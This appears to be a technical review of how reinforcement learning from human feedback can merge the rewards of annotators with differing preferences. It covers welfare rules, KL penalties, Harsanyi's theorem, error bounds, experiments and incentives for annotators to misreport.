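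### Training depends on differences in merged reward

For one prompt, let m(y) be the merged reward of response y, and let τ be the weight of the KL penalty. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the well-known formula for the best policy:

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(m(y)/τ)

The odds of one response over another are therefore their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(Δ/τ), where Δ is their difference in merged reward. The second factor can be called the reward-based odds.

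Park and colleagues write their rule in two ways. The logged version is the exponential mean. The unlogged version is the average of (exp(αr_i) − 1)/α over the annotators. They describe the two as equivalent for the optimal policy because the logarithm is an increasing function. That is true when training simply picks the best response, since both versions rank responses identically. It is false under a KL penalty, as the running example shows for α = −1 and τ = 1:

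| Version | Merged reward of X | Merged reward of Z | Reward-based odds of Z over X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | 0.06 | 1.00 | 2.55 |
| Logged, 2 added to all rewards | 2.06 | 3.00 | 2.55 |
| Unlogged | 0.06 | 0.63 | 1.77 |
| Unlogged, 2 added to all rewards | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.08 |

Adding 2 to every reward divides all the unlogged differences by exp(2), or 7.4, so the trained model barely departs from the reference model. If the shift is the same on every prompt, the developer can compensate by dividing τ by 7.4. But comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. If the fitted rewards are 2 higher on some prompts than on others, no single τ corrects both, and training changes the model's behaviour much more on some prompts than on others for reasons unrelated to the annotators.

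The logged version is essentially the only one without this problem. Suppose a developer trains on f(m), where m is the exponential mean and f is an increasing function. A common shift of c leaves the odds unchanged only if f(m + c) − f(m′ + c) = f(m) − f(m′) for all m, m′ and c, so f must be a straight line. Its slope is harmless because multiplying the merged reward by a positive number has the same effect as dividing τ by that number. *The Sign Estimator* relies on this when it estimates the average reward only up to a positive factor.

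The logged version also fails if the annotators' zeros shift separately. Shirali and colleagues prove that only a weighted sum, plus a constant, ranks responses the same way for every set of reward functions that fits the comparisons. They note that this result, the RLHF counterpart of the separate-zeros theorem, rules out maximin and the Nash product. The plain mean is also safe under a KL penalty, because shifting one annotator's zero adds the same amount to every response's mean.

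### Merging each response or the whole policy

Park et al. merge the annotators' rewards first and then average over the policy's responses. Zhong et al. and Chakraborty et al. first compute each annotator's expected reward over all prompts and responses, then merge these expectations. The order makes no difference for the plain mean, but it usually does for a nonlinear rule, as *AETDICE* (2026) explains for reinforcement learning with several objectives. Researchers in that field call the first order expected scalarised returns and the second scalarised expected returns.

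Take two annotators, three responses and the lowest reward as the rule:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Even mix of a and b (expected rewards) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Merging the annotators' rewards separately for each response selects c, because a and b both have a merged reward of 0, and so does any mix of them. Merging the annotators' expected rewards selects an even mix of a and b, which gives each annotator an average reward of 0.5.

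The exponential mean leads to the same disagreement. Merging rewards for each response selects c when α is below about −0.82. Merging expected rewards selects the even mix for every negative α, because no policy gives the two annotators more than 1 in total and the even mix splits that total equally. A KL penalty moves both policies toward the reference model. Suppose τ is 0.1, the reference model gives each response a third of the time, and the merged reward is the lowest reward. The trained model then gives c 96% of the time if we merge for each response, and 16% of the time if we merge expected rewards.

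In the running example, with α = −1 and no KL penalty, a policy trained on rewards merged for each response always chooses Z. If expected rewards are merged instead, the policy chooses X 17% of the time and Z 83%. Mixing responses in this way allows compromises that no single response offers. Here the expected rewards are (1.35, 1.35, 0.65), with a merged value of 1.06 compared with 1 for Z alone.

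Zhong and colleagues prove their reward-function results only for deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. With a single prompt, such a policy can't mix a and b, so maximising the lowest expected reward again selects c. With two equally common prompts that both offer these rewards, it could answer one with a and the other with b. Language models normally sample their responses, so the comparison with mixed policies is more relevant to them.

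Which order is better depends partly on how often the same person uses the model. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends merging each outcome when a user's benefit comes from a single run of the policy, and merging expectations when it comes from many. For example, someone who asks once about a bereavement gets only one reply, so a fair average is of little help to them, but the average matters more to someone who asks for jokes every day. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) adds that scoring each moment separately makes sense when some combinations are dangerous in themselves, even briefly.

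*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* goes further and claims that only merging expected returns can guarantee fairness, which seems too strong. The even mix of a and b gives one annotator a reward of 0 every time, and if an "annotator" is a group of users who each ask one question, half the members of each group get 0 and half get 1. Averages over prompts can also hide the fact that the same people keep getting low rewards on one topic, if the model serves them well on others. A developer can limit this by merging expected rewards separately for each topic.

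### Harsanyi's theorem and the coin flip

Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities explains why both orders have awkward consequences. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, shows that if individuals and society all maximize expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, though some weights may be zero or negative. The weights are positive if society must also prefer a gamble that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and treating everyone alike makes them equal.

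To sketch the proof, let w(r) be society's value for a reward vector r, and let t be the midpoint of r and another reward vector s. Every annotator is indifferent between t and a coin flip between r and s, because both have the same expected reward. Society must therefore be indifferent too, so w(t) is the average of w(r) and w(s). The same argument works for flips with any other odds, so w is linear in every direction and is therefore a weighted sum of the entries of r plus a constant.

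Merging by the lowest reward always violates one of the assumptions. If the developer merges the rewards for each response, c ranks above a coin flip between a and b, even though both annotators expect a higher reward from the flip (0.5 against 0.4). If the developer merges expected rewards instead, the flip scores 0.5 while a and b each score 0, which is impossible in a ranking by expected value because the average of 0 and 0 is 0.

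Amartya Sen objected that in Harsanyi's original version the weights could depend on the particular utility functions. Mongin answered this objection by adding the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The same weights then apply to every list of utility functions, provided the options vary in at least two dimensions. A developer needs this version because the merging rule should not depend on which rewards the annotators turn out to have.

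The harder objection concerns fairness. Compare three policies by their merged values:

| Policy | Plain mean | Lowest reward, merged per response | Lowest expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a = (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between a and b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin flip between (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a coin flip between a and b is fairer than a for certain, because it gives both people a chance. This equality before the draw raises the value only in the last column. One can also prefer the third policy to the second because the two annotators end up equal whichever way the coin lands. This equality after the draw raises the value only in the middle column. Harsanyi's rule gives no weight to either kind of equality.

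Harsanyi replied in 1975 that moral decisions are not exempt from the rules of rational choice. One argument for his view is that valuing the coin flip for its own sake leads to inconsistency, because if the coin lands on a, flipping again looks better than accepting a, and the decision never ends. This argument is weaker for a language model that answers thousands of requests, because the mix then describes how often each annotator's favourite appears, not just the chance of getting it. Another reply is to include the value of fair treatment in each person's utility. Ordinary annotation can't capture that value, since annotators compare two finished responses and never see how often the model gives each.

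Rejecting expected utility doesn't automatically help either. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, generalise Harsanyi's result without requiring completeness, continuity or independence, the main axioms of expected utility. In their version, society ranks gambles as someone with an equal chance of being each individual would. These rankings still give no weight to equality before or after the draw, but they can rank definite outcomes in ways that economists usually regard as egalitarian. For example, if individuals weight the outcomes of a gamble by rank, society weights people by rank, as an ordered weighted average does.

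McCarthy and colleagues thereby suggest that the choice between c and the even mix could be settled by asking whether an annotator would rather have 0.4 for certain or an even chance of 1 and 0. The calculation above assumed that everyone prefers the gamble because its expected reward is higher. But Bradley–Terry rewards come from choices between definite responses, which don't show how people feel about risk. If annotators' attitudes to gambles fit the utility function g(r) = −exp(−r), they slightly prefer the certain 0.4, and merging their rewards by summing g(r_i) for each response follows Harsanyi's theorem exactly.

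That sum is the unlogged exponential rule with α = −1. The logged version breaks the theorem's assumptions whatever the annotators' utilities are, because the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of separate terms. A developer who uses the exponential family with a negative α therefore has to choose between agreeing with Harsanyi's theorem and keeping the trained odds independent of the common zero. The plain mean does both, but only if the rewards are already the right utilities.

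### Training algorithms

Merging rewards for each response requires few additions to the usual training process. The developer computes the merged reward of every response the model samples and passes it to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Park and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each change to the policy small.

Merging expected rewards requires weights that change during training. Let V_i be annotator i's expected reward under the current policy. A small change in the policy changes the exponential mean of these values by a weighted average of the changes in V_i, with weights proportional to exp(αV_i). The developer can therefore train on a weighted mean of the annotators' rewards at each step and then update the weights. If α is −1 and two annotators have expected rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73 on every prompt, including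 prompts where the second annotator gets the higher reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues take this to its limit. Their objective is to maximise

min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The algorithm estimates each group's expected reward under the current policy, finds the lowest, makes a PPO update using only that group's reward, and repeats. With a and b, the updates alternately push the policy in opposite directions. The best policy under this objective is also the best policy for some fixed weighted mean. Here the weights are equal, so a, b and c have weighted rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which produces the 16% share for c. In the running example, annotator 3 is never better off than the others, so the algorithm trains on annotator 3's rewards alone.

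*APPA* (2026) warns that updating on one group at a time can stall learning once that group improves. Its method gives every group some weight, based on the group's past rewards, and returns to the plain mean when the groups' rewards are almost equal. *MPO* (2025) says that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and that using several reward models with reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute.

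Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, reduce the cost by turning the problem into a series of weighted means. If π_1, ..., π_N are the policies one would train for each annotator alone, the best policy for a weighted mean with weights w_i is proportional to

π_1(y)^w_1 × ... × π_N(y)^w_N

This follows from the formula for the best policy, because multiplying exponentials adds the rewards in their exponents. After training one policy per group, the developer can try new weights without further training. This is practical for five groups but not for 5,000 annotators.

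Xiong and Singh introduce the power mean as a rule for each response, but their algorithm merges expected rewards, which they describe as an alternative way to measure performance. Merging expected rewards can favour a different policy, as a, b and c show. They also subtract the KL penalty from each expected reward before merging. With the exponential mean, subtracting it afterwards would give the same result, because the penalty shifts every expected reward by the same amount. With the power mean, the order matters, and every expected reward has to stay positive after the subtraction.

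Some developers would prefer to skip reward models and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. For this approach, Shirali and colleagues prove that a loss that leads to the best policy for the average reward can learn only from pairs on which all types of user agree, even if every type labels every pair. They conclude that a developer who wants both that policy and efficient use of the data has to train individual reward models.

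### Pessimism

Park et al. and Zhong et al. both assume a fixed dataset, so the developer can't ask annotators about new responses that appear during training. A fitted reward function may overrate a kind of response that no annotator compared, and training will then steer the model towards it.

Both papers guard against this with a confidence set. It contains the reward functions whose predicted differences on the recorded pairs are close to those of the fitted functions. The developer scores each policy by its merged value under the least favourable reward functions in the set, then chooses the policy with the highest score. Suppose one policy has a fitted value of 1.5 and a range of 0.3 to 2.7 across the set, while another has a fitted value of 1.2 and a range of 1.0 to 1.4. Under this pessimistic rule, the developer chooses the second policy because its lowest value is higher.

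This caution concerns estimation error rather than inequality, so it applies to the plain mean too. The two concerns can interact under maximin. An annotator with few comparisons has a wide range of plausible rewards, and so a low worst case. That worst case may determine the whole score, which would give the most influence to the annotators the developer knows least about.

Finding the pessimistic policy is hard for a large model. Zhong and colleagues suggest alternating between improving the policy and making the rewards less favourable. Their simulation had only 729 deterministic policies, few enough to compare them all.

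### How the error falls with more data

Zhong and colleagues bound how far the merged value of the chosen policy falls short of the best deterministic policy's:

shortfall ≲ C* × √((k² + D k² log(D)/N + log(N/δ)) / n)

- n is the number of comparisons from each annotator, and N is the number of annotators.
- D is the number of original features, and k is the number left after compression.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails.
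- C* measures coverage. It is large if the best policy's responses have features that some annotator's comparisons hardly varied.
- The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons from each annotator. Adding annotators reduces only the middle term, which comes from learning the shared function. Each annotator's personal weights still have to be learned from that annotator's own choices.

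For 1,000 features, k = 3 and δ = 0.05, the expression divided by n takes these values:

| Annotators | Value | Bound relative to separate fits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,231 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 638 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 81 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 0.17 |

The last column compares these with a value of about 1,000 for separate fits. The hidden constants make the exact ratios unreliable, but the pattern shows that sharing helps only when N is well above k², and that the benefit then levels off. The annotators' weights must also differ enough to reveal all k directions.

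The theorem requires n to be much larger than D, which limits its use more severely. With 4,096 features, each annotator would have to make many thousands of comparisons. That is feasible if an "annotator" is a large group whose members' labels are pooled, but not if it is one person who labels 50 pairs.

Zhong and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of C* × √(k/n), which leaves a gap of about √k between this lower bound and their upper bound, even with unlimited annotators. They prove the same upper bound for the Nash product, the plain mean and the lowest expected reward, but for the Nash product the hidden constant depends on where the reward scale's zero is set. An error in one annotator's expected reward affects the geometric mean in proportion to the ratio of that mean to the annotator's expected reward. If rewards lie between −3 and 3 before the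 constant C_0 is added, this ratio can approach 61 when C_0 is 3.1 but stays below 7 when C_0 is 4.

They also show that the policy is approximately Pareto optimal, meaning that no other deterministic policy can raise one annotator's expected reward by more than a small fraction without lowering another's. The bound on that fraction is N times the bound on the shortfall, so the guarantee is weak when there are many annotators.

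Park and colleagues' bound has a similar structure. The term for learning the shared function shrinks as the total number of comparisons, N × n, grows, and the term for learning personal weights shrinks as n grows. Some of the bound's constants grow quickly with the range of rewards, because it is hard to infer the exact size of a large reward gap from choices.

Their bound also contains a constant that depends on α, and the proof that this constant is finite has a gap. It divides an error in the exponentials of rewards by an error in reward differences, which can be zero even when the error in the exponentials is not. If an annotator's true rewards for two responses are 1 and 0 and the fitted ones are 2 and 1, the fitted difference is correct. But at α = −1 the exponentials differ by 0.63 for the true rewards and 0.23 for the fitted ones. This is the problem of separate zeros again. Zhong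 and colleagues avoid it by fixing C_0 and assuming that the comparisons vary along every feature.

One fix is to measure each annotator's rewards relative to a reference response that appears in the comparisons, so that an error in a reward's level is also an error in a reward difference. If the rewards lie between −R and R, the unlogged rule can then magnify an error in one annotator's rewards by at most exp(|α|R). For R = 3, this factor is 2.5 at α = −0.3, 20 at α = −1 and about 3.3 million at α = −5. Because the error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, moving from α = −0.3 to α = −1 would require about 67 times as many comparisons to keep the same guarantee.

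The logged rule behaves better in the worst case because, for any α, its merged reward is never wrong by more than the largest error in any one annotator's reward. But when α is very negative, the error in the worst-off annotator's reward passes almost unchanged into the merged reward, whereas under the plain mean, independent errors across 1,000 annotators largely cancel.

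## Testing the trained result and the annotators' reports

The axioms describe what a rule does with correct reward vectors. A developer can't use them to determine whether switching rules will noticeably change how the trained model treats each annotator, or whether the annotators reported their preferences honestly.

### Experiments on the choice of rule

An experiment that isolates the effect of the rule has to keep the individual reward functions, the language model and the prompts fixed. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) came closest in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They asked small groups of people in the UK to write down their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model wrote 16 statements that the group might agree on, and a reward model used each person's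 written opinion to predict how much they would agree with each one. A welfare function then merged the predictions to pick one of the statements.

In one experiment, Bakker and colleagues picked statements by the mean, the Nash product or the minimum of the predicted ratings, and participants rated the results on a seven-point scale. If the choice of function mattered, each function's picks should have scored best when that function was applied to the actual ratings, but none did. The only difference that chance could not easily explain was the opposite of what the functions were meant to produce, since picks by the mean did better on the group's lowest rating than picks by the minimum. Bakker and colleagues suggest that picking by the mean had already helped the strongest dissenters, which left the other functions little to improve.

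On questions that divided the group, picking by the mean produced a unanimously acceptable statement 41% of the time, compared with 32% for the same language model without the selection step. The difference between two ways of selecting is probably smaller than this modest gain.

The paper does not discuss another possible explanation. The reward model learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person, so its training data did not determine whether one person's predictions were too high or too low compared with another's. Such errors do not affect the mean, but they may make the wrong person's prediction the lowest. The experiment may therefore have tested maximin with badly set zeros.

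Chakraborty and colleagues report clearer differences, but they changed more than the rule. GPT-4 played two groups of annotators with conflicting tastes. The researchers compared their maximin method, which learns one reward model per group, with pooled reward models trained on different mixtures of the groups. GPT-4 then judged each trained model's answers to 50 prompts against those of the untrained model, once for each group's taste. These are the average win rates over three such pairs of groups:

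| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin over two reward models | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Pooled, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, 2 to 1 for group A | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 for group A | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Pooling clearly hurts a small minority. In one pair of groups, the pooled reward model's accuracy on group B's choices fell from 70% with equal groups to 42% at 10 to 1, which is worse than guessing. But this doesn't show that maximin is better than the mean, because taking the mean of the two group reward models would also have given group B half the weight. The closest comparison is with the second row, since the maximin reward models seem to have come from evenly split groups, and there group B gains about 4 points. With 50 prompts per pair, each average has a standard error of about 4 points, so that gain could easily be noise.

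Park and colleagues trained summarisation models at five values of α, from −∞ to ∞, but they merged three ratings of a summary's quality (accuracy, coverage and coherence) rather than different people's rewards. They published one summary per value of α for each of five Reddit posts, and no scores. With only one sample per setting, readers can't separate the effect of α from ordinary variation between samples. Some of the summaries are wrong. For example, one post was by someone who had not run for a year and a half, but in the summary at α = 0, the writer started jogging immediately after pregnancy.

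Their other experiment supports modeling annotators separately. They used 5,373 comparisons from each of five annotators, which is more than most developers have from one person. Individual reward functions predicted new choices better than a pooled model did, provided the researchers also trained some of the language model's layers.

### Welfare as a measure of success

Two papers from 2026 report several welfare measures, which is more informative than an average alone. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 users who gave different weights to qualities such as stability and speed, and who labelled short clips of walking robots as good or bad. The paper compares one policy for everybody, one policy per user, and one policy for each of two, three or five groups of similar users. It reports the mean utility, the mean among the worst-off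 30% of users, and the geometric mean.

Dividing users into three or five groups gave the best results on all three measures. With only 50 or 100 labels per user, a separate reward function for each user was too unreliable, while a single policy for everyone worked poorly for users with unusual tastes. But each group received its own policy, so the experiment doesn't show how to merge the groups' reward functions to train a shared policy.

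Reporting several measures also makes some errors visible. For one simplified version of the method, Kim and colleagues give a mean utility of 0.413 and a geometric mean of 0.421. The geometric mean of a set of numbers cannot exceed their ordinary mean, so either one figure is wrong or the two come from different runs.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a welfare function earlier in the process, to decide whose comparisons get human labels. An AI model predicts the preferences of many simulated people, and the developer has the budget to replace only 20% of its predictions with human labels. Each person's utility is the accuracy of their labels in the resulting dataset. The developer can double the weight of a chosen tenth of the people, and can use a concave power function to favour people whose preferences the AI predicts badly.

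Changing both settings together raised the chosen group's label accuracy by about 4 points, but the effect almost disappeared after training. In the two datasets where the researchers compared four settings, each measure of how well the policy predicted the preferences of people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points across the settings. Choosing comparisons by the researchers' method instead of at random improved the same measures by at least 0.37 points.

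When everyone had equal weight, the power function, with a power of −5, had little effect even before training. It raised the label accuracy of the worst-off tenth by less than 0.3 points. In one dataset, utility started at an average of 0.82 overall and 0.77 among the worst-off tenth. Ding and colleagues add 0.5 to every utility before applying the function, so a small gain for someone at 0.77 counts only (1.32/1.27)⁶, or about 1.25, times as much as the same gain for someone at 0.82. The function mattered more once the chosen group had double weight. That weight alone raised the group's label accuracy by 9 to 10 points, to far above everyone else's. Adding the power function cut the group's gain to about 4 points and raised the label accuracy of the worst-off tenth by 1.2 to 1.5 points. A developer should calculate such ratios before running an experiment, because a power that looks strongly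 egalitarian may give nearly the same results as the mean when people's utilities are close together.

### Why a difference may fail to appear

If one candidate response is best for every annotator, all the monotonic rules rank it first or tied for first. In the main evaluation by Bakker and colleagues, everyone in the group was on the same side for about half the questions. The candidates also came from a model that already wrote conciliatory statements, so there may have been few like X, which two people love and a third dislikes.

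A strong KL penalty can hide a difference even when the rewards conflict. Suppose the reference model gives X, Y and Z a third of the probability each, and compare the plain mean with the exponential mean at α = −1:

| KL weight τ | Annotator 3's expected reward, plain mean | Annotator 3's expected reward, α = −1 | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.27 | 40 |
| 10 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 3,700 |

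The last column gives roughly how many prompts each trained model would have to answer for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. These numbers are for the case where every prompt involves the same conflict and the evaluators measure rewards exactly. If only a tenth of the prompts involve a conflict, the average difference shrinks by a factor of ten and the experiment needs about a hundred times as many prompts.

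Before training, a developer can sample responses to a large set of prompts and merge the annotators' rewards for them under each candidate rule. If the rules give the highest reward to different responses on 2% of prompts, the choice of rule matters little for most users, but it may matter a lot on those prompts. The evaluation should concentrate on them and report how common they are. It should also collect new human judgements, because the fitted reward functions may contain the errors that training exploited.

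### Checks on the merged reward

A developer can test the reward-merging code without training a model. The table gives the correct results for the exponential mean at α = −1.

| Check | Correct result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder X's rewards from (3, 3, −1) to (−1, 3, 3) | The merged reward stays at 0.06 | Some annotators still have extra weight or their own scaling |
| Add 2 to all rewards | Every merged reward rises by 2 | If only the gaps change, the code omits the logarithm; if the ranking changes, the rule depends on a fixed zero |
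| Add 5 to annotator 3's rewards for every response | The winner changes from Z to X | If nothing changes, the code is computing the plain mean or re-centring the rewards |
| Transfer one unit, from (3, 3, −1) to (3, 2, 0) | The merged reward rises from 0.06 to 0.93 | If it falls, α has the wrong sign |
| Compare (4, 1, ·) with (2, 2, ·), setting annotator 3's reward to 0 in both and then to 5 in both | (2, 2, ·) ranks higher both times | If the order reverses, the weights depend on rank |

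The sign of α is easy to get wrong because some economists write the parameter with the opposite sign.

The third check has to be interpreted differently from the others. A rule averse to inequality is supposed to respond when one annotator's level changes, but part of that level depends on where the zero is set by convention. The check is useful for measuring how often the winner changes when the developer shifts one annotator's rewards by a plausible error in the zero. In the running example, a shift of 0.31 is enough to change the winner. If the developer intended to use the plain mean, any change in the ranking is a bug.

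The last check can pass even when the indifferent annotator affects training. Independence of unconcerned annotators guarantees only that the ranking stays the same, but with a KL penalty, training also depends on the size of the gaps between merged rewards. With τ = 1, the merged rewards multiply the odds of (2, 2, ·) over (4, 1, ·) by 1.09 if annotator 3 has 0 in both and by 1.42 if annotator 3 has 5. If annotator 3 has −5 in both, the factor is 1.001, so training hardly distinguishes two responses about which the other annotators disagree strongly. An annotator whose fitted rewards are all 5 units too low can therefore remove almost all of the other annotators' influence on training. The unlogged rule avoids this problem, but its gaps depend on where the common zero is set, while the plain mean has neither problem.

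Some developers will train one network to predict the merged reward, because running hundreds of individual reward functions is slow. This network takes text as input, not the annotators' rewards, so the developer can't test it by reordering those rewards. The developer must search held-out responses for suitable pairs, such as two whose reward vectors are nearly reorderings of each other, and check that the network's scores for them agree on average. Pairs on which all annotators prefer the same response are also worth collecting, because pooled linear reward models can reverse even a unanimous preference.

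### Noise and the lowest reward

Estimation errors particularly distort a rule that depends on the lowest reward. Suppose every fitted reward has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. For Z = (1, 1, 1), the lowest of the three fitted rewards averages 0.58 instead of 1, because the lowest tends to have a negative error. If 100 annotators all have a true reward of 1, the lowest fitted reward averages −0.25.

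This bias barely affects a response with rewards (3, 3, 0.8), since only annotator 3 is likely to have the lowest fitted reward. Maximin should rank this response below Z, but with these errors it ranks the response above Z about 64% of the time. The noise therefore puts a response at a disadvantage because its rewards are equal across annotators.

The exponential mean is less sensitive to these errors. With many annotators and α = −1, the same errors lower every response's merged reward by about 0.125, which doesn't change the ranking. The bias can change the ranking when the errors are larger for some responses than for others. With standard deviations of 0.3 for a familiar kind of response and 0.8 for an unfamiliar one, the biases are 0.045 and 0.32, so the unfamiliar response loses 0.275 relative to the familiar one only because its estimates are more uncertain. In general, the bias is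 about |α|/2 times the variance of the errors. The developer can check how much this matters by refitting the individual reward functions on random resamples of the comparisons and counting how often the winner changes.

The same bias affects reports about the worst-off annotators. If an evaluator identifies the lowest-scoring tenth of annotators and reports their average reward on the same prompts, the group will include some who scored low by chance, and the result will look worse than it is. Evaluators can avoid this by identifying the group on half the prompts and measuring its rewards on the other half.

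### Annotators who exaggerate

Park and colleagues give an example of deliberate misreporting. Annotators divide probability between two answers, and one annotator's honest opinion is (0.6, 0.4). All the others report (0.2, 0.8). The developer pools these opinions at α = −∞, which means taking the lowest probability given to each answer and rescaling:

- If everyone is honest, the lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. Dividing by their sum gives (1/3, 2/3).
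- If the first annotator instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 2/15. Dividing by their sum gives (0.6, 0.4), which is exactly that annotator's honest opinion.

In terms of rewards, the annotator has exaggerated a gap of 0.41 to 1.87. The trick works however many others there are, because the rule looks only at the lowest probability for each answer. Other values of α limit it. With ten annotators, nine of whom report (0.2, 0.8), the first answer's pooled share is:

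| Pooling | Honest report (0.6, 0.4) | Exaggerated report (0.99, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Average, α = 1 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Geometric mean, α = 0 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Lowest, α = −∞ | 0.33 | 0.95 |

Inequality aversion thus gives people an incentive to seem badly served, and the incentive grows with the weight a rule gives to those who do. The axioms do not cover this drawback. Under maximin, even better-off annotators can exploit it. In the running example, annotator 1 could report rewards of 3, −5 and −5 for X, Y and Z. Maximin would then pick X instead of Z, which would raise annotator 1's true reward from 1 to 3 and give annotator 3, whom the rule is supposed to protect, −1.

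### Charging annotators for their influence

Park and colleagues propose to remove the incentive with payments. They adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a scheme from auction theory that charges each participant for the loss their presence causes to others. It has four steps:

1. Each annotator reports an opinion, and the developer chooses a measure of the distance between opinions.
2. The developer picks the pooled opinion with the smallest total distance from all the reports.
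3. For each annotator, the developer adds up the distances between the pooled opinion and everybody else's reports, and then works out how small that total could have been without this annotator.
4. The annotator pays the difference.

Suppose an annotator's total loss is the payment plus the distance between their true opinion and the pooled one. The last part of step 3 doesn't depend on what the annotator reports, so the annotator wants the pooled opinion that minimises the sum of its distances from their true opinion and everybody else's reported opinions. The developer will pick that opinion if the annotator reports honestly, so honesty is the best choice whatever the others report.

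For example, let annotators 1 and 2 have the opinion (0.2, 0.8) and annotator 3 have (0.6, 0.4). If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the pooled opinion from each report, the pooled opinion is the plain average.

| Annotator 3's report | Pooled opinion | Distance from true opinion | Payment | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.148 | 0.087 | 0.236 |
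| (13/15, 2/15) | (0.42, 0.58) | 0.064 | 0.222 | 0.286 |

Exaggerating brings the pooled opinion closer to annotator 3's own, but the extra payment outweighs the benefit. But annotators 1 and 2 each pay 0.019, while annotator 3 pays more than four times as much for honestly reporting a minority opinion. A developer who chose a negative α to protect minorities would probably not want to charge them the most.

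Park and colleagues also prove that, for suitable distances, the rule in step 2 reproduces their formula for pooling opinions. The distance has to change with α, so the result can't help anyone choose α. It also doesn't cover α = −∞, the value in their example of misreporting. Their statement needs a correction at α = 0, because the divergence in the table gives the average instead of the geometric mean. Swapping the divergence's two arguments fixes this.

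The scheme relies on strong assumptions about annotators, namely that they care about the pooled opinion on each question, that their dissatisfaction matches the developer's distance formula, and that a unit of distance is worth the same amount of money to all of them. It also doesn't prevent several annotators from coordinating their reports. Park and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the charges as taxes, or that companies could adjust annotators' pay. A company could pay everyone a fixed fee and subtract the charge, which would leave the incentives intact. But *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls financial incentives often impractical, and it would be difficult to explain to a crowdworker why an honest answer reduced their pay.

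### Truthfulness without payments

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* studies what a developer can achieve without using payments. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can raise their own expected reward by misreporting, whatever the others do. Neither maximin nor the plain mean is strategyproof. In the running example, the mean picks X, but annotator 3 can switch the choice to Z by reporting −5 for both X and Y.

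In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can destroy almost all the average reward that the mean should have achieved. In the paper's construction, one annotator claims to care strongly about a feature of the responses that nobody cares about, and the developer then trains the policy towards responses that have this feature and little else to recommend them.

A fully strategyproof method would be even less attractive. The paper proves that with k annotators, any such method can leave the average reward at no more than 1/k of the best possible. The proof treats the choice of response as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Suppose each of three annotators has a favourite response, worth 1 to them and 0 to the other two, and a fourth response is worth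 0.99 to everyone. Following one annotator gives an average of 0.33. Choosing between two fixed options can be worse, since both may be worth nothing to anyone.

The theorem covers every possible set of preferences, so a developer can avoid its conclusion by making additional assumptions. The paper's method combines the median of the annotators' weights for each feature with a pessimistic choice of policy. It assumes that policies can produce every combination of average feature values within a box, so the developer can set each feature's average without affecting the others.

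Under that assumption, ignoring estimation error, the best policy pushes a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. Exaggerating doesn't help an annotator, for the same reason as with a median of rewards. But the assumption is doubtful for language models, because a developer can't make replies both as thorough and as short as possible. When features constrain each other, an annotator may gain by misreporting the weight of one feature to influence another.

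When the weights are estimated, annotators still have a small incentive to lie. The paper bounds it by a multiple of √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. The multiple is small only if each annotator's comparisons cover the features of every policy that a lie might bring about, a stronger condition than ordinary training guarantees require. The shortfall in average reward has two parts, one of order √(d/k) and one of order k√(d/n), where k is the number of annotators. Adding annotators reduces the first part but increases the second, unless each annotator also labels many more pairs.

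The first part also depends on the median weight being close to the mean. That is reasonable if annotators' weights are spread evenly around a central value, but not if a minority cares much more than the majority. If two thirds of annotators have a weight of 1 on some feature and one third have −3, the median is 1 and the mean is −1/3. The method then rewards the feature when it should penalize it, however many annotators there are.

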